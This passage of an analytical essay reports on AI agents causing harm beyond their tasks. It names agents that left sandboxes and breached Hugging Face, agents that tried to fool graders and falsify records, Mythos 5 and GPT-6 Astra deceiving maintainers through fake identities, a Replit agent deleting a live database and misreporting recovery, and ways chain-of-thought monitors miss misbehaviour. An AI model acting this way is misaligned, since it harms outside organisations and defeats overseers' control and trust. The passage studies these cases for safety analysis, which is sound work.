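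Developers and operators are now deciding how much of this infrastructure to open to AI. In December 2025, US and Australian cyber-security agencies and partners in other countries published cautious guidance on using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to send data out of the control network instead of letting an AI system in, and not to rely on language models for safety decisions.

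Much of the power industry's use of AI is in forecasting and planning. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced in April 2025 that it would use Google's AI tools to speed up its review of applications to connect new power plants. A mistake in that review could delay a plant or let a bad design through, but the tools don't operate the grid's circuit breakers.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported in November 2024 that 75% of the UK financial firms they surveyed were already using AI. More than half of the uses involved some automated decisions, though only 2% were fully autonomous. The US government's health-technology office found that 71% of the hospitals it surveyed used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Epic's sepsis tool is one example of this kind of AI. When one company supplies the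 same model to hundreds of hospitals, all of them are exposed to the same flaws.

These surveys are older than the AI agents of 2026 and probably understate current use. They also count AI systems without measuring what each system can access, which matters more to the argument. On the available evidence, AI seldom controls heavy equipment directly but is increasingly used in the offices around it.

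Access to a company's office computers can be enough to disrupt infrastructure. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to get into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. There was no sign that they had reached the operating controls, but the company shut the pipeline down because it feared they might, and drivers in several states queued for petrol. An AI agent with access only to email and invoices could cause a stoppage in the same way if its behaviour alarmed the people who run the equipment.

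### Why most outages are short

Despite these connections, most of the failures described here ended within hours or days. The FAA's ground stop lasted less than five hours. It was the third nationwide stop in 25 years, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "FAA leader faces Congress" (2026). In Ukraine in 2015, the distributors sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They still had staff who knew how to do this, the kind of alternative Geer wanted to keep.

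Redundancy usually works. Teams and several other Microsoft services moved to another gateway and recovered well before email did. L3Harris said it had moved thousands of sites from copper to fibre largely without interruption. Someone who looks only at famous outages will overestimate how often faults spread, because people rarely write about routers that engineers replaced without trouble.

This record counts against the idea that a single mistake could collapse modern infrastructure. It is weaker evidence about how infrastructure would withstand an intelligent opponent, because each accidental fault stayed the same while people studied it. An intelligent opponent could have looked for another route after L3Harris blocked the router in El Dorado, or renamed the CrowdStrike file when staff came to delete it.

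### What competence adds to a spreading fault

The Conficker worm shows how adaptation can make an attack harder to stop. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected computer used the date to generate 250 website names and checked those sites for new instructions. Defenders generated the same names and registered them first, which kept the worm's creators from using them. In March 2009, the creators released a version that generated 50,000 names a day, of which each computer tried 500. If defenders had missed 100 of a day's names and the creators had registered them, each computer would have had about a 63% chance of reaching at least one that day.

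People took months to write the new version of Conficker. A competent AI system might adapt in the same way within hours, and differently on each network. It could also create the conditions for a failure that would otherwise happen only by chance. Microsoft's defect caused no harm for more than three months, until reduced capacity, extra traffic and peak demand coincided. If three such conditions are unrelated and each holds 10% of the time, they coincide 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. A system that knew about the defect and could influence the traffic wouldn't have to wait for those hours.

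An AI would need a reason to disrupt shared infrastructure, and its objective could supply one. An agent told to make one company's messages arrive faster might find that it could do so by overloading a shared gateway and pushing other customers off it. Nobody has documented such a case, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was grading them did treat an outside company's computers as a means to a score.

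Some features of current AI systems reduce the danger that connection adds. The Morris worm could run on almost any computer it reached, but a leading language model needs hundreds of gigabytes of storage and expensive chips, which limits where it can copy itself. AI services also depend on the infrastructure they might disrupt. Microsoft's outage took down its own assistant, Copilot, and Protos reports that the outage also broke the links that feed Microsoft 365 data to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. A system that planned well would avoid disabling infrastructure it needs, which gives people some protection from a deliberate blackout but none from an agent that doesn't foresee the consequences of its actions.

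Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages. They own the source code, can test attacks on a copy of the system, and can change the design to eliminate a whole class of faults. Microsoft plans to have AI agents help its engineers analyse system health data during outages, which might have reduced some of the confusion in November. An attacker has no comparable access unless it is an AI agent that the defenders have let into their systems.

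Once defenders know the fix, they still have to deploy it. One urgent Microsoft fix took five or six days to reach all of the company's systems, according to an internal memo, and a Microsoft executive has now set a goal of deploying such fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection. Attackers don't have to worry about breaking systems, but defenders must check that each repair is safe, and AI that finds flaws faster leaves less time for each check. Companies usually catch a bad update by sending it to a few machines first and waiting to see whether it causes problems. CrowdStrike skipped that step with its July 2024 file, which crashed 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes.

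## Tests of AI agents on simulated and live networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI agents by giving them computer networks to break into. These agents can produce new plans, unlike a computer worm, which can reach thousands of machines but can't produce new ones. They also have access to networks, whereas a model in a coding test, however ingenious, can reach only a few files. Some of the tests measure how far an agent can get when its task is to attack. Others recorded what agents did to people and systems outside the task, which is closer to the harm that a highly capable general AI could cause.

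### Attacks on simulated networks

The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks (*cyber ranges*), imitates the network of a small company. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

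OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished too, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 might be luck. The scores also depend on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

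The Last Ones was also an easy target, because nobody defended the network and an agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, and that its ability to attack well-defended ones was unknown. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so this failure is poor evidence about what it could have done to the operational technology.

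AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The agent had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The technology journalist Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, a difference too large to be explained by luck. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

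The network had automatic protection on its machines, but again nobody was watching for intruders. It was small, used no cloud services and lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows defence for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

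AISI had also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore a weaker measure of how well the models break in from outside. But the case resembles the traffic system that Krakovna and colleagues imagined, whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. Specialists designed Zero Energy to be secure but left a hole they didn't know about, and the models found it.

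These tests support one part of the premise about competence, that a more capable system finds more ways to reach its objective. They can't show whether any of those ways would cause harm that isn't part of the objective, because the harm in these tests, breaking in, was the objective.

### 122 runs with live internet access

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one, but learned about the models' conduct instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that kept it away from AISI's other systems, but could use the live internet to download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

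AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. It proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

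The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment made for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. This case therefore doesn't support the premise that some effects can't be undone in time. AISI did warn that in several instances harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

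The agent's task was to solve the range, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence. The agent lied to a stranger because the lie might help with its task, much as in the toy thought experiment about the false gas leak. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

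### How far AISI's set-up explains the behaviour

An agent instructed to break into a network has already learned that breaking in is acceptable on some networks. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions identified the networks the agent could attack and named several systems it could not, but they didn't explain how it could use the internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell a model with alignment training to leave the public alone. The programmer Simon Willison held the testers responsible, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

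AISI had also made some of the tasks harder than it intended. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the range without going beyond the intended scope. Zhong and colleagues had found that models often cheat on programming tests that honest work can't pass, and a seemingly impossible task may have had the same effect here. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the range as intended.

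The traveller's assistant would have no such invitation to attack. AISI had no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests, and the rate of 10 runs in 122 does not show how often an agent booking taxis would deceive someone.

It is also uncertain whether the agent knew that the people were real, as AISI's evidence was mixed. If the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario, its behaviour is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person. But the malicious code was real whatever the agent believed, so the maintainer would have been no safer. An agent that can't reliably tell a simulation from the internet is dangerous on the internet even if it intends no harm.

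The agents' activity began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of that alert. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer.

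The internet connection also let the agents help one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used these. AISI had meant each run to be separate, but all the agents could access GitHub.

### Comparing Mythos 5 with the other models

The totals make Mythos 5 look more than eight times as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI ran it more often, and several actions could come from one run. It is fairer to count runs:

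| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The true difference could be much smaller than the observed gap, because the runs weren't independent. Later agents picked up what earlier ones had left, and most of the behaviour belonged to one sustained line of activity. If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large, with Mythos 5 doing worse, only about 2% of the time.

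The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run in 20 would have a 63% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

Even a reliable difference between Mythos 5 and Sol wouldn't isolate the effect of capability, because different companies trained them on different data and rewarded them for different things. Anthropic said it planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts.

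### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI's next study compared three models from one developer in a simulation where an attack could not reach anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises the results, which AISI published on 28 September. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

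Astra used methods similar to those of Mythos 5 in July. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified the problem. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't explain all the behaviour.

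Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Marklund and colleagues had suggested that a system might stay safe by asking people about doubtful outcomes. In AISI's simulation, an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Loosemore claimed that a sufficiently intelligent system would check its plans with people. Astra understood that it should check, but it sometimes attacked without an answer from a person.

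The 29.2% figure is probably too high for an agent under close supervision, because a person who read the request might have refused it. But many people use agents so that they don't have to read every request, and for them the automated reply is more realistic.

AISI considers the study's main weakness to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. A model might attack more freely if it thinks no real person can be harmed, or less freely if it suspects that someone is grading its conduct. Disguising the simulation better may not solve the problem. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

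The July runs partly make up for this weakness because their targets were real, while in the September simulation AISI controlled the targets and the wording of the task. In both, agents created fake identities and tried to get malicious code past a reviewer. This makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour as a quirk of one test, though both began with a task that involved hacking.

### Skill and willingness

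GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out in that order, and each completed attacks more often than the one before. The percentages combine how often a model tries to attack with how often it succeeds, so the increase is weaker evidence than it appears that competence makes a fault worse.

Suppose that two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, and that the weaker one succeeds in 15% of its attempts and the stronger in 75%. They would complete attacks in 6% and 30% of runs, which is close to the figures for Sol and Astra. The stronger model would be no more willing to attack, but it would do five times as much damage. This is enough for the argument, which is about a fault of the same size in a more capable system.

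The models probably also differed in their willingness to attack. AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models, and some of these, such as posting from a fake account, take little skill.

OpenAI's own tests put the models in the opposite order. It reported that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra 0%, as quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, a software security company, complained that OpenAI's launch announcement had left out the independent findings, which appeared only in a longer document. The tests compare as follows:

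| Test | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy | Completed runs in which the model took control | 0% | 100% |
| AISI's simulated internet | Runs with a completed attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test of authorised targets | How often the model went beyond its target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks | Flags for more serious misbehaviour | Baseline | About half as many |

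AISI's results and OpenAI's needn't conflict, because a model can respect a boundary in one kind of situation and ignore it in another. Phan and colleagues had found that Astra's cheating varied just as much between kinds of work. A developer can train a model to avoid a known mistake, and the model will then do well on a test for that mistake. AISI also drew on past incidents and concluded that they help evaluators find related failures, but it called discovering new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

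### Better behaved and harder to watch

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that the company considers Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Most of these tasks were ordinary company work, so the simulation may be a better guide to everyday conduct than a hacking exercise.

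OpenAI also judged Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra did much better than its predecessor on easy, medium and hard attacks against real products, although neither model solved any in the hardest category.

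OpenAI's two judgements are compatible, as the example of the booking program and the general assistant shows. Even if Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol, its expected harm is higher when each failure does more than twice as much damage. That much extra damage is easy to believe, because Astra can take over a network that Sol always fails to take over. Nobody has measured the difference, though, because a responsible test prevents the damage that would have to be measured.

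The halving is open to doubt. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. The system card reports that Astra can control this text better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the flags in the Codex simulation also depended on reading the chain of thought, some of the apparent improvement might be misbehaviour that went undetected. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but mostly in tests where researchers had instructed it to, so the finding gives little reason to think that Astra hides things without being told to.

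AISI has a similar difficulty with cheating. It reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and wrote that to the best of its knowledge no model had cheated in them without being caught. It can't be certain, because reviewers can only count the cheating they find. AISI expects more capable models to discover ways to cheat that nobody foresaw, or to try harder to hide their cheating.

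### What the missing safeguards would have prevented

AISI removed protections that most users can't remove. OpenAI's classifiers are meant to block the attacks that Astra carried out, and OpenAI added a second system to detect misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to a model with its filters off and isn't an estimate for the released product. To fairly test Narayanan and Kapoor's view that limits on power can contain a capable system, researchers would need to restore the filters, assign a person to monitor the agent, and measure how often it still succeeded.

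But developers and their testing partners do run these models without filters to find out what the models can do, and AISI wrote that the practice had been common. The agents AISI ran in July had open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time. It also concluded that harm may come from capable agents running inside a laboratory as well as from people misusing public ones. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents in their own tests had reached outsiders by mistake.

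## Incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems

AISI's agents failed to get their malicious code into anyone's software. About two weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and took administrative control of some of its systems. OpenAI published a long technical report on the breach and let METR read the agents' messages and reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check what the agents were trying to do, which is rarely possible with such incidents.

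### The task

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it got in. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure. Like AISI, OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. It installed software through a package server, a machine in OpenAI's research network that kept copies of public programs.

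Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent given an impossible task could only fail or look for another way to succeed, and some agents had budgets that let them keep looking for days.

About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

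### Two months of warnings

The incidents began in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file it needed. The agents all used the same login, so others found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the server.

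OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this. In late May, one team saw notes and forbidden internet use. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server, and the next day a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable. Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't yet know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

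The agents caused the outage on 4 July by overloading a shared server, much as the copies of the Morris worm overloaded machines. They had no reason to cause it deliberately, since they needed the server themselves.

### The breach

On 7 July, OpenAI's researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. By the next day, some had regained internet access and found a new way to leave notes, in the names of folders on the rebuilt server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

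Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could calculate the right one for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, while others tried to falsify the record of their actions or tamper with the scoring itself. One agent with a large budget gave assignments to hundreds of others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the rest.

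The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and shared them. Early the next day, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information, including login details for Hugging Face's internal systems. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

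About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of source code, and obtained login details for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also used other people's accounts to store stolen material and run commands.

### Detection and damage

The attack lost most of its force before anyone intervened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew by then that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was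 affected.

OpenAI's first useful alert came on 19 July, about a different problem. Agents running another unreleased model had found digital keys that the earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator rights on the package server. From there they took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

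OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were attacking another company. It then stopped the active ExploitGym runs within a day, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. OpenAI was able to stop the agents, but, as Wiener had feared, nobody there had the information needed to do so sooner.

The known damage was modest for an attack of this scale. Hugging Face had to replace login details and reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents changed one private collection of source code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Some of the harm can't be reversed, however, because agents copied private data into public datasets, and there is no way to make sure that nobody kept a copy.

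### What the agents were after

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR's account fits the sequence of events better, since the agents could already calculate the flags before they attacked Hugging Face, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

METR's evidence has limits too. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught several errors in the agents' analysis and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. The timing of the main events is more certain because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records also cover it.

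The check that the agents expected did not exist. METR's understanding is that OpenAI's version of the test looked only at the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received full marks. A less capable agent that had somehow obtained the right flag might have submitted it and harmed nobody. These agents anticipated how people might catch them, and did much more harm trying to avoid detection. Similarly, the airport assistant hides its plan because it can predict that the traveller would object.

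This explanation does not depend on malice. The agents treated Hugging Face much as Russell's optimiser treats a variable that its objective omits. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

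But the agents did understand that people would object. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research. Loosemore thought a sufficiently intelligent system would not do this. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part, though at least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

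### How training contributed

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to post a message on a simulated social media site with a particular "updated" time, which the site offered no way to set. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly, and training rewarded it for this.

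The objective in that task was misspecified in an ordinary way, since it counted whether the time was right and ignored how the agent had changed it. No harm resulted, because the machine contained nothing of value. But in one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often as training went on. The same habit then led agents to leave their sandboxes and enter another company's servers. This is the clearest real example so far of a harmless narrow fault becoming serious when a capable system has more to act on.

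How much of the difference came from capability is less clear. The research model did most of the damage, but it was about as large as Sol and had received more training in persistence and teamwork. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each kind it launched, so the 95% figure can't show that the research model was more likely to attack. Time also mattered, since agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

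Communication made the agents more capable as a group. METR thinks they reached some milestones that no single agent would have reached alone. For example, if an agent sacrificed its own attempt in order to learn about the scorer, only the other agents could benefit. Connectivity between agents added to their competence in this case, although the argument treats the two as separate.

The message board also made an uncommon failure widespread. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were no more than 6% of them. Most of the agents active on the board when the attack began joined the attack. A tester who had examined the agents one at a time, without letting them communicate, could easily have concluded that few would attack an outside company. The 700 attackers were not 700 independent failures, because most of them were following up on the discoveries of a few.

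### Agents with ordinary tasks

Agents on a hacking test can reasonably be expected to hack, but the incidents in Australia and the United States that OpenAI confirmed in September are harder to explain by the agents' assigned task. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report on four cases in which OpenAI's agents were collecting data, with no instructions to test anyone's security. When a website blocked them, they looked for another way in.

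Two of the attempts, in late May, targeted a University of New Mexico digital library and Data USA, a public collection of employment and education data. Both apparently failed. On 18 June, an agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics service, where it reached figures on health spending and some non-public files. Two days later, an agent tried to enter the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but officials said it obtained no private information.

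The agent at the Medicare service exposed some statistics, but the Australian authorities have found no evidence that it reached patients' records. They opened a forensic investigation and criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to notify them. An agent that behaved the same way might do much more harm if the blocked page belonged to a hospital's patient database.

This case is similar to the airport example. In both, a person asks for information, the easy way to get it is blocked, and the agent breaks a rule that the request didn't mention. A human researcher facing the same block would probably have emailed the department or used older figures.

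Companies other than OpenAI have also had such incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have.

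### Agents already in use

Companies' customers have also had simpler accidents with agents. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate customers' live databases from their development databases.

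TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes another coding assistant, which leaked passwords while reviewing proposed changes to a program. Its instructions directed it to an access token in a file that also contained passwords for other company systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant collected all the settings stored on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It then admitted the mistake and recommended changing the passwords. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company that discovered the leak with its own monitoring product and so has a commercial interest in such stories.

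| Case | What people asked for | What the agents reached | Known harm | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Solve hacking tasks using one specified flaw | 41 servers, login details, private code and data | Exposed data and a large clean-up | OpenAI learned of it nine days after the attack began |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Complete security tests | Three organisations | Malicious package ran on 15 systems | Up to about three months before disclosure |
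| Australian Medicare statistics, June 2026 | Collect data | Spending figures and some non-public files | No known exposure of patients' records | About three months before OpenAI notified Australia |
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Build an application, then make no changes | A customer's live database | Deleted data, later recovered | The customer noticed quickly |
| Password leak, reported by NordLayer | Review changes to a program | Passwords for several company systems | Exposed passwords | Three weeks |

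The two coding agents, like the programs at Knight and Boeing, didn't need to be clever to do harm, because their users had already given them the access they used. In the first three cases, the agents had to obtain at least some of their access themselves, which takes skill. Least privilege can prevent accidents like the two coding cases, but the developer also needs barriers that will withstand an attack if an agent can break through its limits.

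In these five cases, harm also went unnoticed longest when the affected system kept working. Lemkin could see that his data was gone, but a copied file looks the same as before, so its owner may learn of the theft only when somebody checks the records.

### Faulty tests or dangerous agents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It blames OpenAI for testing models the company knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company has also published its findings and added round-the-clock monitoring, according to Inc. Russia.

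A lot of evidence supports California's view of the cause. The sandbox had a way out, hundreds of agents shared one login, many tasks were impossible, and staff let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software used in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure on the same test. These are the company's own figures. It also designed the experiment after it knew what had gone wrong, so the protection may be weaker against a failure nobody has seen before.

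The faults in the test explain how the agents got out and why so many of them were looking for another way to succeed, but not why agents continued after recognising that the attack was wrong. Tasks can also be impossible in ordinary use, because files go missing, websites block access and flights sell out. The Australian agent met an obstacle of this kind. If agents tend to break rules when they can't finish a task honestly, their users will regularly put them in that position without meaning to.

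The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably needed. Each problem can make the other more dangerous, and engineers can work on either one. OpenAI's own explanation combines impossible tasks, persistent models and the influence of messages from other agents. Even if the suit is right, capability mattered, because the weaknesses in OpenAI's network did no harm until agents were good enough to find them. Agents discovered several flaws in the package server that its maker hadn't known about, and a simpler program would have stayed in the sandbox.

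Supporters of the argument sometimes overstate the evidence too. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to hack, and OpenAI had removed the filters that normally restrain them. The Australian case involved no hacking task and no known serious damage. So far, no documented incident combines an everyday request, a capable agent acting on its own, and severe, irreversible harm. The argument implies that such cases are possible, and these incidents make that more believable without confirming it.

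### Counting incidents

The number of known incidents rose quickly in late 2026. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and introduced new rules for reporting them (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). In October it disclosed another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but didn't find or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

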